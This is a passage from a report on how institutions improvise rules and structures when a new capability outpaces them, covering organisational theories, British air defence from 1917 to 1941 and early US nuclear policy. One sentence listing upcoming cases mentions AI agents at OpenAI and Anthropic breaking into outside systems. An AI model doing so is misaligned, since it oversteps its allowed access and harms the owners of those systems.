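# How institutions improvise doctrine and structures when a new capability outpaces them

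## What improvisation means in an institution, and what theories predict about it

An institution improvises when it builds rules, offices and procedures while already working under them. Governments, armed forces, universities and companies normally prefer to study a problem, draft a policy, and find money and staff before they start. That order breaks down when somebody acquires a new capability faster than the organisation in charge can plan for it. The organisation still has to act, so its members use whatever they already have, most of it made for other purposes, and adapt it as they go. Anthropologists, management scholars, sociologists, political scientists and historians have all written about parts of this process, and they disagree about what drives it and how it tends to end.

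### Seven terms

A *capability* is something new that an organisation, its rival or its product can do, such as the tank's ability, first shown in 1916, to cross trench lines under machine-gun fire. *Doctrine* is an organisation's agreed account of how to use a capability, guard against it or hold it back. For example, the Royal Navy's practice from 1917 of sending merchant ships in escorted convoys was doctrine against the submarine. *Structure* means the offices, chains of authority, budgets and staff that carry doctrine out, such as the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, whose job includes writing down the army's methods.

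*Improvisation* is designing an arrangement while operating it, with little or no separate planning stage. In Normandy in 1944, American soldiers welded steel from German beach obstacles to the fronts of their tanks to cut through hedgerows, and within a week three in five of the tanks in the breakout carried some kind of cutter, according to *Stopgap Weapons as a Feature of Warfare*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre. A *borrowed part* is an existing rule, body, method or group of people reused for a different purpose. The German 88 mm gun is a mechanical example. Engineers designed it to shoot down aircraft, and crews used it against tanks.

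A *mismatch* is a point where a borrowed part relies on an assumption that does not hold for the new capability. Ordinary military procurement assumes that soldiers can wait for equipment to be manufactured. American troops facing insurgents' roadside bombs in Iraq could not wait, so they covered their vehicles in scrap metal that became known as "hillbilly armor".

*Entrenchment* is the process by which a temporary arrangement becomes permanent or passes into law. The Hedgehog, an anti-submarine mortar from a British naval office for miscellaneous wartime weapons, stayed in use with other navies well after 1945. Many other improvised arrangements end. The German army in the First World War, and the US 12th Army Group and British Eighth Army in the Second, all ran systems for collecting lessons from the fighting. The paper *The Military as a Learning Organisation* reports that these systems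 ended with the campaigns that produced them. NATO countries began setting up permanent ones only in the early 2000s.

### Acting before there is a plan

The definition of improvisation comes from management research. Moorman and Miner (1998), in *Organizational improvisation and organizational memory*, treat it as a matter of degree: the closer together in time an organisation composes an action and carries it out, the more it is improvising. In a companion paper on new products, *The Convergence of Planning and Execution*, they contrast this with the usual assumption in marketing that a firm reviews its information, composes a plan and then executes it. The measure is useful because it covers only timing, leaving open whether the result is any good and what people made it from.

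An organisation's memory affects how its improvisation turns out. Moorman and Miner separate procedural memory, or skill in routines people can run without much thought, from declarative memory, or knowledge of facts. They expected routines to make improvised action quicker and more coherent but less novel, and factual knowledge to make it more novel but slower. If so, when a new capability catches an institution unprepared, better-drilled staff will respond faster, but their response will look more like their old job. A well-drilled institution that quickly produced something unfamiliar would be evidence against this prediction.

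### Working from the stock at hand

Theories about the materials of improvisation go back to the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who described the *bricoleur* in *La Pensée sauvage* (1962). The London Review of Books, reviewing the new translation, *Wild Thought*, describes him as a kind of odd-job man who solves technical problems with accumulated odds and ends. Lévi-Strauss contrasted him with the engineer, who, at least in principle, starts from the project and obtains the tools and materials it calls for. The bricoleur starts from a closed stock of leftovers from earlier jobs, which he kept because they might be useful some day. He begins by looking back over this stock to work out what each piece could do in the new job. A block of oak might serve as a wedge or a pedestal, but its uses are limited because its earlier use has already fixed its shape. Where he puts it also changes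 where every other piece can go, and the finished object is a compromise between what he wanted to make and the materials he had.

Lévi-Strauss was writing about myth, and used the bricoleur, or odd-job man, as an analogy for how myths reuse the remains of older stories. He admitted that the contrast between the bricoleur and the engineer is less sharp than it looks, since engineers also inherit a stock of knowledge and equipment. But he maintained that the engineer tries to get beyond the limits of that stock, while the bricoleur stays within them.

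Management scholars turned this into a theory of organisations. In *Creating something from nothing*, Baker and Nelson (2005) studied 29 firms that were short of resources and responded very differently to similar surroundings. One entrepreneur, a farmer with abandoned coal mines under his land, ran a discarded diesel generator on methane from the tunnels and sold the electricity. Baker and Nelson defined bricolage as making do by "applying combinations of the resources at hand to new problems ..." (quoted in *When Is Less More?*, 2022). Those resources can be social or institutional as well as physical, so the idea can also be applied to governments.

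Most of the later research that *When Is Less More?* surveys found that bricolage, or making do, helps new ventures, but some studies found that it damages performance. The firms Baker and Nelson studied suggest one reason for the split. According to a summary by Business Psychology, a site on workplace research, the firms that grew made do selectively and saved their scarce resources for what growth depended on, while firms that made do as a rule survived but did not prosper. A business that makes do in everything also tends to end up with customers who accept makeshift work, so it has little chance to learn what more demanding customers would want.

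If bricolage theory is right that the stock of existing parts constrains the result, an improvised arrangement should fail where a borrowed part still reflects the assumptions of its original use. Someone who knew the part's history should have been able to identify those points in advance. The theory explains little if the failures come mostly from lack of money or from newly designed parts.

### Ready-made answers and respected models

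Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, doubted that organisations always start with a definite task, as Lévi-Strauss's handyman does. They described "organised anarchies", in which goals are inconsistent, members do not understand how their own methods work, and participants drift in and out. They had mainly universities in mind, but thought the description fits almost any organisation some of the time, especially public bodies.

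In such a place, four streams run more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions that call for a decision. A solution here is a product someone already has. The paper's example is the computer, which is more than a remedy managers discover when payroll gets difficult; it is "an answer actively looking for a question". Each occasion for a decision is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they are carrying at the time, and the outcome depends heavily on that mix.

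The three then built a computer simulation with 20 time periods, 10 choices, 10 decision makers and 20 problems. To complete a choice, the decision makers must spend as much energy on it as all the problems attached to it require. In each period every decision maker, and every problem, moves to whichever open choice looks closest to completion, within the limits of who and what has access to it. The organisation has 5.5 units of energy per period, which a "solution coefficient" of 0.6 reduces, so its useful effort over the whole run is

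5.5 × 20 × 0.6 = 66 units.

Each problem takes 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units of energy to solve, depending on the load Cohen and colleagues set, so all twenty take 22, 44 or 66 units. Even under the heaviest load, there is in theory enough energy to solve them all.

Across 324 simulated situations, the average organisation left only one of its ten choices unmade, but 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. It made its choices mainly by "oversight" and "flight". In oversight, decision makers make a choice quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. In flight, a choice is delayed until its problems move to a more attractive one, and is then made without solving any of them. Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86 per cent of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, against 54 per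 cent of the unimportant early ones.

These runs support the claim that organisations can make many decisions while solving few problems. They do not test the idea that made the paper famous, that solutions exist before their problems. Solutions enter the simulation only as that coefficient of 0.6, a rate of flow, and not as ready-made answers that could be matched to problems. The evidence for that idea is the verbal argument and the university studies behind it. The idea can still be checked, because it predicts that when a new capability arrives, the remedy an institution adopts should be older than the problem, and someone should already have been promoting it for a different reason.

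Organisations also borrow from each other. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) asks why organisations in the same field look so similar, and argues that people make their organisations more alike by trying to change them. It identifies three pressures behind this. Coercive pressure comes from the state and other bodies an organisation depends on. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in the same places and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure, the most relevant to new capabilities, comes from uncertainty. When managers cannot tell which methods produce which results, or cannot agree on their goals, they copy an organisation they believe to be successful. One of the paper's examples is Meiji Japan, whose government sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy and postal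 system in Britain.

An organisation can gain legitimacy from resembling a respected one, even if the borrowed form does not suit its own task. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts that the less well understood a capability is, the more alike organisations' responses will be, and that they will choose models for their reputation, with little evidence that those models fit the new problem. A solution copied from an admired peer suggests this process, whereas one already available in-house suggests the garbage can model of Cohen and colleagues.

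### Who makes an armed force change

The theories described so far barely address power, yet someone has to decide that the old way is no longer adequate. Scholars of military innovation have argued for decades about who makes that decision.

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that armed forces left alone keep their existing doctrine, because their officers rose by mastering it and a new one threatens budgets, standing and independence. Doctrine changes when civilian leaders, alarmed by a dangerous rival, overrule the generals. The civilians usually need a few maverick officers to supply the technical knowledge that ministers lack.

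Stephen Rosen rejected most of this in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that mavericks have little influence inside their own service and that a civilian's order does not give officers the conviction or skill to carry it out. In his account, peacetime innovation starts with senior officers who have earned respect by the old standards. They form a new theory of how the next war will be fought and create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. In American carrier aviation, one of his main examples, naval flyers gained a path to high rank that did not run through battleships. The change is secure once the younger officers reach command, which can take a generation.

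Posen's theory predicts that an institution will change its doctrine after a visible outside threat appears and outsiders insist on change. Rosen's predicts that the changes that take hold will be those for which senior insiders create career paths. The theories disagree about causes, and their mechanisms also work at very different speeds. A new path to promotion cannot explain what an institution does in the first year after a capability surprises it, though it may explain which of that year's arrangements still exist twenty years later.

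Both accounts also deal mainly with the top of the institution. The 88 mm gun fits neither account well. A German army review of 1937 dismissed its use against tanks, and its later adoption for that role owed a good deal to people in the field who had tried it. Scholars in this area have also mostly kept the word "innovation" for changes that improved fighting performance, so reforms that made it worse have received less attention than they deserve.

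Posen and Rosen asked who introduces new doctrine. The historian I. B. Holley, also a general in the US Air Force reserve, spent his career studying what happens without it. He came to the subject as a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery in early 1943, when operational researchers showed that what the instructors were teaching was wrong. His book *Ideas and Weapons* (1953) used the American air arm of the First World War as its case because the records of the Second were still secret. *Technology and Military Doctrine* (Holley 2004), a collection of later essays, restates its argument that superior weapons guarantee nothing unless suitable doctrine guides their use, and that new devices too often reach the troops in quantity but are barely exploited.

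Holley used "doctrine" more narrowly than it was defined earlier, to mean whatever an armed force officially approves for teaching about how to carry out a task. Doctrine in this sense guides but does not bind. To explain why doctrine lags, he began with the nineteenth-century naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan's observation that one or two energetic people can improve a weapon, while a change in tactics has to overcome the inertia of a whole conservative profession. Holley thought the trouble was also procedural, and so easier to fix. The US Army of the 1970s had many organisations working on doctrine, but he doubted that any had written down how to gather experience from the field, analyse it and turn it into something to teach.

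Doctrine in Holley's sense distils experience, and at first nobody has experience with a new capability, so the people writing its doctrine must extrapolate or borrow from experience with something that looks similar. His argument predicts that an institution that acquires equipment or specialists before agreeing how to use them will get little from either until it has a working channel for reports from the people doing the job. An office that achieved a lot with good tools and no shared method would be evidence against his argument.

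### Controls that come too early and plans for show

Holley's lag concerns using a capability. The British scholar David Collingridge described the harder problem of restraining one. His *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) sets out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the harm is plain, industries, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of his cases. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse, on the assumption that some of them will be mistaken.

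Collingridge's dilemma predicts that early rules will be strict but aimed at the wrong danger, or at least not the main one, and that later rules will identify the danger correctly but give way to the people who by then depend on the technology. An early rule that aimed at the right danger and lasted would be an exception. Improvised rules can also become entrenched, just as the technology can, though this is not central to Collingridge's argument. A hasty rule acquires staff, forms and people who have learned to live with it, and it may then survive after its original reason is found to be mistaken.

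Some rules restrain nothing, and the American sociologist Lee Clarke described an extreme kind in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He examined plans for events that no organisation had ever managed successfully, such as the oil industry's plans for cleaning up a very large spill in Alaskan waters, which were tested when the *Exxon Valdez* was wrecked in 1989. He called such plans "fantasy documents". The planners have almost no relevant experience, so they claim that the event resembles something experts know how to handle, and they plan for that instead. The plan may be useless as a guide and still serve its purpose, which is to persuade regulators and the public that somebody is in control. Clarke did not accuse the planners of lying, since many of them believed what they wrote.

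A fantasy document is hard to recognise from the text alone, since a sound plan for an unprecedented event would also have to rely on comparisons. The test is whether staff follow the document in the first real emergency and it helps. If Clarke is right, they will put a fantasy document aside and improvise, and its most careful passages will turn out to be the ones that outsiders had demanded.

### Four questions for nine cases

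Nine cases can support or contradict these predictions. Four are historical: British air defence, American nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and computer-network security. Five concern artificial intelligence since 2023: the UK's AI Security Institute, the safety frameworks of AI developers, the emergency measures at OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside systems, the placement of outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the US federal response. The cases can show how improvisation proceeds, but not how often it works better than planning, because an organisation improvised in all nine.

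The same four questions apply to each.

1. *What outpaced whom?* The answer names the capability and the organisation that was responsible for it, and says how far behind the organisation was and who noticed. Posen and Rosen give different answers to the last part.
2. *What did people borrow?* Each part has an earlier purpose and an owner. Its age and origin help to separate a solution that was waiting for a problem from a copy of a respected model.
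3. *Where did the borrowed part not fit, and how did anyone find out?* A mismatch can come to light in an exercise, through a critic, in an accident or in an attack, and the cost of finding it rises steeply along that list.
4. *What became of the arrangement?* It may have lapsed, given way to something designed for the purpose, or hardened into a permanent office or a statute, with or without a repair to the parts that did not fit.

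## British air defence and the bomber, 1917 to 1941

In the summer of 1917, German Gothas, twin-engined aeroplanes with a crew of three, began to bomb London in daylight. The British army and navy had built their defences to catch airships at night. Over the next 23 years, the British turned those defences into a system that could guide a fighter pilot to a bomber he could not yet see. The Royal Air Force spent most of those years planning to win the next war by bombing the enemy's country, but in 1941 a civil servant found that most of its bomber crews were not getting within five miles of their targets.

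### The Gotha raids and the two Smuts reports

The first big raid, on 25 May 1917, killed 95 people, most of them in or near the Channel port of Folkestone. According to H. A. Jones's official history, *The War in the Air*, nobody had warned the town, although Dover had reported the bombers an hour and a half earlier. On 13 June the Gothas reached London, where they killed 162 people and injured 432, more than in any other bombing attack on England during the war. Eighteen of the dead were children at a school in Poplar. A second London raid on 7 July killed 54 people and injured 190, and British anti-aircraft shells caused 65 of those casualties.

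The defenders had plenty of pilots but no means of coordinating them. On 7 July, 95 pilots took off, and those from the army flew 21 different types of aircraft. The pilots attacked one at a time from every direction and shot down one Gotha. In June the government had obtained two good fighter squadrons from the Western Front, but the army took them back on 5 and 6 July. The bombers were over London within hours of the squadrons' return to the front.

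On 11 July 1917 the War Cabinet set up a two-man committee of Prime Minister David Lloyd George and Jan Smuts, a South African general who had fought against the British in the Boer War. Smuts did the work, and Lloyd George was a member in name only. Smuts produced two reports, as Airminded's *Jan Smuts, zeroth air minister?* (2025) points out, although histories often refer to "the Smuts report". His report of 19 July, on home defence, led to the London Air Defence Area. His report of 17 August, on air organisation, led to the Royal Air Force (RAF), which began work in April 1918.

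In the home-defence report, Smuts explained that a single aeroplane with incendiary ammunition could destroy an airship, so the defenders had never needed to concentrate their guns or fighters. But they now needed massed guns to break up close formations of bombers, and squadrons trained to attack together. He asked for both, and for one officer to command the whole defence of London. Three days earlier, Sir David Henderson, who ran military aviation at the War Office, had advised him to put observers, communications, aeroplanes and guns under a single commander.

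Henderson was also the expert behind the August report, according to the RAF Museum's *Report by General Smuts on Air Organisation*. In the extract reprinted as *Airpower's Magna Carta* (2009), Smuts argued that an air fleet, unlike artillery, could fight its own campaign far from any army or navy. He thought that destroying cities from the air might soon become the main business of war, and cited the recent raids on London as evidence. He also remarked that people had until then treated a separate air service as a matter for after the war. The idea of a separate service therefore predated the crisis, as the garbage can model of Cohen and colleagues predicts, and the raids gave its supporters an opportunity to advance it.

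### Ashmore's command

Brigadier-General Edward Ashmore, an artillery officer who had learned to fly, took over London's defences on 5 August 1917. He received almost nothing new. His command consisted of parts that other people had set up for other purposes:

- **Guns and searchlights** came from the army's existing anti-aircraft commands at London, Harwich, Dover and the Thames and Medway.
- **Fighters** came at first from six home defence squadrons, which the Royal Flying Corps had raised mainly to fight airships at night.
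- **Observers** came from the Royal Defence Corps, a home-service body of soldiers. The police later took over most of their posts.
- **Telephone lines** belonged to the Post Office. Even the colour codes for air-raid warnings followed the colours of the printed forms on which its exchanges passed them on.
- **A plotting table** stood at the Horse Guards building in Whitehall. Telephone operators placed markers on a large map there, in colours that matched the face of a clock, according to the encyclopaedia page WordDisk's *London Air Defence Area*, so that staff could see how old each report was.

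Lord French, who commanded the army at home, asked for a ring of 190 guns about 25 miles from London. The War Cabinet had promised new guns to merchant ships, which were under attack from submarines, so French had to begin with 34 taken from elsewhere in Britain. For public warnings, officials considered tramcar bells and street lamps before choosing maroons, the sound bombs that ships fired from a small mortar as distress signals. Manufacturers already made maroons for the Admiralty and the Board of Trade and could supply large numbers quickly. Boy Scouts with bugles drove round the streets to sound the all-clear.

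Two weaknesses remained. Gunners could not tell friend from enemy, and on 22 July 1917 they hit two British aircraft. French responded by separating the weapons by area, with guns breaking up formations in the outer ring and fighters waiting further in. The second weakness was that, for much of the campaign, controllers had no quick way to tell pilots already in the air where a bomber was. After the Folkestone raid Henderson had asked to experiment with radio, but the Admiralty objected that his signals might jam the fleet's.

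The attackers also switched to night aeroplane raids from September 1917. By the last raid, the aeroplanes were leaving about five minutes apart and attacking independently, so there was no formation to break up. The guns fired "curtains" of shells at the sound of engines, sometimes 20,000 rounds in a night. At £2 a shell, this often cost more than the bomb damage, and it wore out the equivalent of 13 or 14 guns.

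Historic England's *First World War*, a guide to anti-aircraft sites, calls the London Air Defence Area the world's first integrated air defence system. Some of its plotting was working early. A chart in the National Archives combines reports from eight anti-aircraft stations on the raid of 18 December 1917. But the full system was not ready before the last aeroplane raid, on the night of 19 May 1918. Two weeks later, the defences had 10 of a planned 664 sound locators, and only 166 of their 376 fighters were fit for use. Ashmore later said that his reporting network, in which observers across south-east England supplied reports for one central map, was completed in September 1918.

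The defenders still had their best night during the last raid, when seven of the 43 bombers that set out did not return. Guns shot down three, fighters shot down three, and one came down with engine trouble. Jones credits faster aircraft and pilots who had become used to flying in the dark. The German bombers then went to support their army in France, so no raid ever tested Ashmore's finished network.

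### Observers on land and a gap at sea

The government dismantled most of the system after the war, but in 1924 Ashmore tested a small network of volunteer observers in Kent. In 1925 it became the Observer Corps, whose members served as part-time special constables. In late 1926 he told a London audience that the eastern counties had posts six or eight miles apart, all linked by telephone, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *To Defend London* (1926).

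Observers on land could not give warning of bombers that were still out over the sea. Jones's 1935 volume on the raids compared London with Paris to show how much this mattered. Bombers on their way to Paris had to cross the Allied lines, where somebody always saw them, and of about 500 that tried, only some 50 bombed the city. London's attackers arrived over open water, and 116 aeroplanes bombed it. Jones thought that Britain would need warning posts at sea, that the difficulties were "perhaps insuperable", and that the only lasting defence was to bomb the enemy harder. The army had tried concrete sound mirrors on the coast, but even in good conditions they detected aircraft at only about 20 miles, or five minutes' flight for a bomber at 240 mph.

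The solution came from an enquiry about a radio "death ray". Early in 1935 an Air Ministry official asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station at Slough, whether such a ray could disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it would need an impossible amount of power. But Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their radio reception, and he worked out that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy for a receiver to detect.

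Watson-Watt and Wilkins tested radio detection of aircraft near Daventry on 26 February 1935. They used the BBC's short-wave station, which was already broadcasting to the Empire, as the transmitter and put a receiver in a van in a field a few miles away. An RAF Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam, and the signal wavered when the bomber was up to about eight miles away. The test showed that an aircraft was there, but not its range, bearing or height. This was enough for Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, then in charge of RAF research, to find money for a chain of purpose-built stations, later known as Chain Home.

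### Working out interception before the radar existed

Henry Tizard, a chemist who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on the science of air defence, saw that detecting bombers would not be enough to intercept them. A fighter has to fly to where the bomber will be, but a report of the bomber's position is already out of date when it reaches the controller. Britain had no working radar chain in the summer of 1936, so Tizard persuaded the RAF to practise interception without one.

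At Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, Gauntlet biplane fighters tried to intercept light bombers that played the enemy. Ground staff gave the controllers positions about as good as those expected from radar, after a deliberate delay. At first the controllers calculated each course with plotting instruments, but the bomber had often turned before they finished. By one account the station commander, Eustace Grenfell, lost patience, judged the course by eye and did better. Tizard then supplied a rule that anyone could apply in seconds.

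The controller draws a line on the map between the fighter and the bomber and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's track. He then sends the fighter off at the same angle, on the same side of the line. If the speeds are equal, the two tracks and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, and the aircraft meet at its tip. Suppose they are 40 miles apart, both flying at 240 mph, and the bomber's track is 50 degrees off the line. Half the line is 20 miles, so each aircraft flies

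20 ÷ cos 50° = 20 ÷ 0.643 ≈ 31 miles,

which takes 31.1 ÷ 240 of an hour, or just under 8 minutes.

The method still works if the bomber turns, because the controller can measure the new angle and repeat the step. It also works if the fighter is faster. At 300 mph, the fighter would reach the crossing point about a minute and a half before the bomber, in time to climb or turn. The rule is less useful when the bomber is flying nearly across the line. At 75 degrees, each aircraft would have to fly 77 miles, which takes over 19 minutes, and few bombers would hold a course for that long.

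The trials also showed that controllers needed to know where their own fighters were. The RAF fitted some aircraft with a device that switched on the radio transmitter for 14 seconds every minute so that ground direction-finding stations could take bearings on it. Holley thought doctrine should record what has usually worked in many trials, and Biggin Hill provided those trials before the equipment existed.

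### How a report reached a pilot

Dowding became the first head of Fighter Command in July 1936, and historians usually call the finished arrangement the Dowding system. By 1940 a report travelled like this:

1. **Radar station.** An operator on the coast measured a raid's range and bearing and estimated its height and size. A calculator that engineers had made from telephone-exchange switches converted the measurements into a map reference, which the operator telephoned to headquarters.
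2. **Filter room.** Neighbouring stations often reported one raid as two, or placed it several miles apart. Staff at Bentley Priory, Dowding's headquarters north-west of London, compared the reports and relied mainly on the ranges, which were more accurate than the bearings. They produced a single track and labelled it hostile, friendly or unidentified.
3. **Group.** Tellers read the track over the telephone to the operations rooms. Number 11 Group, for example, covered London and the south-east. Its controller decided which squadrons should meet which raid.
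4. **Sector.** Each group had several sectors, each based on a main airfield. The sector controller ordered the fighters off, followed them by direction-finding, and used Tizard's angle to give them a course and height by radio.
5. **Pilot.** Once the formation leader saw the enemy he took charge of the attack, and the controller stopped giving directions.

Chain Home's radar faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps took over the tracking once bombers had crossed the coast. Observers telephoned their reports to Corps centres, which passed them to the groups and sectors. Plotters in the operations rooms still changed the colour of their markers by the clock and removed the old ones. A bomber flying at 240 mph covers four miles a minute, so a marker five minutes old could be 20 miles out of place.

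The system ran on Post Office lines. *The Air Raid Warning System* (Harrison, 1946), a Post Office engineers' account, describes how the engineers kept developing the network throughout the war as the enemy changed tactics. They also had to economise on lines and equipment.

### What went wrong, and what the system could not do at night

The worst early failure came on 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war. Someone reported unidentified aircraft off the Essex coast, and Hurricane fighters took off to investigate. The usual explanation is that a fault kept the radar station at Canewdon from distinguishing aircraft inland from aircraft out at sea, so its operators reported the Hurricanes as an incoming raid. Controllers sent up more fighters, which appeared as more raiders. Spitfire pilots then shot down two of the Hurricanes and killed one pilot, Montague Hulton-Harrop. Airmen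 called the incident the Battle of Barking Creek, although it happened elsewhere.

Much the same thing had happened in April 1918. A British flying boat lost its way at night off Kent, coastal guns fired at it, and defence aircraft went up to find the enemy. Observers reported some of those aircraft as hostile too, and the alarm stopped work in munitions factories across Kent, Essex and the London district. The officers responsible held a conference and issued new instructions, but over the next twenty years the problem never showed up badly enough in exercises to force anyone to solve it. In 1939 the RAF hurried to fit its aircraft with a transmitter that made a friendly radar echo look different from a hostile one.

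Other faults were easier to find. Chain Home missed low-flying aircraft, so the RAF added stations based on an army radar designed to detect ships. Chain Home also measured height poorly, and to be safe, some squadron leaders climbed higher than their controllers had ordered. Several sector operations rooms stood above ground on the airfields the Germans were bombing. Kenley's staff moved theirs to an empty butcher's shop in Caterham.

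The problem of intercepting bombers at night remained unsolved throughout the Battle of Britain. A controller could place a fighter within a few miles of a bomber, which was enough in daylight because the pilot could then see it. In the dark he could see only a few hundred yards. The Observer Corps, which provided the tracking inland, had to rely on sound. From September 1940 the German air force came mainly at night, and by the following May it had killed more than 40,000 civilians. Dowding correctly insisted that the answer was radar small enough to carry in a fighter, but the early sets worked badly, and his lack of results at night contributed to his removal in November 1940. Better airborne sets and a new ground radar that could follow aircraft over land arrived that winter. British night fighters claimed three bombers in January 1941 and 96 in May, when Germany was already moving most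 of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union.

### The bombers, which had no Biggin Hill

Smuts's report on air organisation had created a service that had to keep justifying its existence, because the army and navy wanted their aircraft back. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, needed a task that neither of them could perform. He proposed bombing the enemy's country until its people lost the will to fight. Richard Overy's *Doctrine Not Dogma* describes how little evidence supported this idea. The survey of British bombing in 1918 was pessimistic and inconclusive. The RAF's other experience came from colonial policing. In one case, described in a military journal in 1938, three aircraft subdued a rebel headman in southern Africa by bombing his settlement and cattle.

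The naval staff objected in 1928 that wars are won by defeating the enemy's armed forces, but Trenchard's view prevailed. In 1941 he argued that German civilians would crack under bombing even though British civilians had not. Admiral Sir Dudley Pound called this "a complete overstatement". The chiefs of staff nevertheless put German morale first among Bomber Command's objectives that July.

Few people had asked whether crews could find a German city at night. Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who led Bomber Command from 1937, warned that many could not, but the RAF had planned to bomb largely by day and abandoned that plan only after heavy losses in the war's first winter. It then judged its success mainly by what crews reported when they landed.

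In the summer of 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young civil servant, to check. Some bombers carried a camera that took a picture by flashlight as the bombs fell. Butt compared more than 600 of these photographs, from 100 raids in June and July, with what the crews had claimed. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle of more than 75 square miles. His report of 18 August gave these figures for crews who said they had attacked their main target:

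| Target or conditions | Within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the crews sent out had not claimed to reach their main target. If they are included, only around one aircraft in five came within five miles of it. Senior officers objected that the weather had been bad and the sample small. Both points are fair, but even if the figure for the Ruhr were doubled, four crews in five would still have been more than five miles from the target.

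Bomber Command first responded by choosing targets its crews could hit. From February 1942 its orders concentrated on whole cities, and the navigation aids and specialist target-finding crews came later that year. According to Overy, its new commander, Arthur Harris, thought it absurd to target morale in a police state and aimed instead to wreck the centres of war production.

### Was 1940 improvised at all?

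The defence of 1940 was arguably not improvised, since the British had 23 years to prepare it, and much of the evidence supports this view. The central map, the coloured markers, the observers' telephones and the single commander all date from 1917 and 1918. By Moorman and Miner's timing test, Ashmore's command was clearly improvised, because he designed it while bombs were falling. The Biggin Hill trials were not improvised, because Tizard worked out a method before anyone had to use it in battle.

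Progress over the 23 years was uneven. Overy argues that the RAF pursued bombing at the expense of an effective defensive strategy until the radar chain was built. As late as 1935, its long-range warning came from a set of concrete sound mirrors. Radar, the interception rule and the filter room all came in the last five years, and the identification equipment came after the fighting had begun. Ministers who insisted on buying fighters in 1937 and insiders such as Dowding also contributed a good deal to the defence, so the case partly supports both Posen and Rosen. The defence also benefited because the German air force never understood how much depended on the sector stations and did not attack them consistently.

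A more serious problem with the objection is that the bombers had just as long to prepare. They belonged to the same service, which favoured them with money and prestige for most of the period, so time alone cannot explain the difference. Fighter Command spent part of that time running exercises in which British aircraft played the enemy, and counted how often interception failed. A comparable test for the bombers would only have required crews to find and photograph a British city on a dark night.

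## American nuclear weapons: custody, war plans and locks, 1945 to 1962

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, before anyone in its government had worked out a doctrine for them. Over the next 17 years, officials had to decide who would keep the bombs, who could order their use, what the bombs should hit, and how to prevent an explosion that nobody had ordered. They handled most of these problems with what they already had, including a familiar type of civilian commission, a bomber force with a wartime theory of victory, and armed sentries.

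### Two bombs and no doctrine

On 25 July 1945 the War Department ordered General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic bombers in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. He was to drop further bombs as they became ready, so President Truman made no separate decision about Nagasaki. On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, set what was in effect the first rule of presidential control over nuclear weapons when he wrote by hand on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority.

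That autumn Spaatz and two other generals considered what the bomb meant for the air force, which was still part of the army. They concluded that it added another weapon to the strategic air offensive but did not change the basic idea. This was a reasonable view of the next few years, since bombs were scarce and only specially modified B-29s could carry them. But it also meant that the air force took its atomic doctrine from the bombing of German and Japanese cities, and from a theory of victory that its airmen, like the RAF's, had adopted with little evidence.

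Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, thought the change was much greater. *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) gave the example of the British defences against the V-1 flying bomb, which on their best day, in August 1944, stopped 97 of 101. Brodie pointed out that if the other four had been atomic bombs, Londoners would not have thought this a good record. He concluded that no realistic defence could protect cities. He also doubted that a larger stockpile would bring much advantage once both sides had enough bombs to destroy each other's cities. He argued that the belief that the victim would retaliate in kind could deter an attacker. A country therefore needed, above all, a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack, and the main purpose of its armed forces would be to avert wars.

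Brodie explained why a country should own the bombs, but not how many it needed or what it should aim them at if deterrence failed. The air force had targets but could not explain well how destroying them would end a war. The official history *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) found that the government used the bomb as a political threat but did "astonishingly little planning" for its use. The favoured concept was an "atomic blitz", which the armed forces could not have carried out at any time in the first five years.

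For part of 1946, official American policy was to put the bomb under international control. A report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would have owned and run the world's mines, refineries and plants for fissionable material, and licensed and inspected civilian nuclear facilities, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of research. The proposed body resembled the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation Lilienthal had run that owned dams across a whole river basin. But the Tennessee Valley Authority had a national government to enforce its rights, and there was no world government to do the same for the new body. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations,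 tried to solve this with penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons until the system was working. The Soviets wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the talks failed. According to research in the compilation, secrecy, security fears and muddled policymaking also helped weaken support.

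### Civilian bombs and military aircraft

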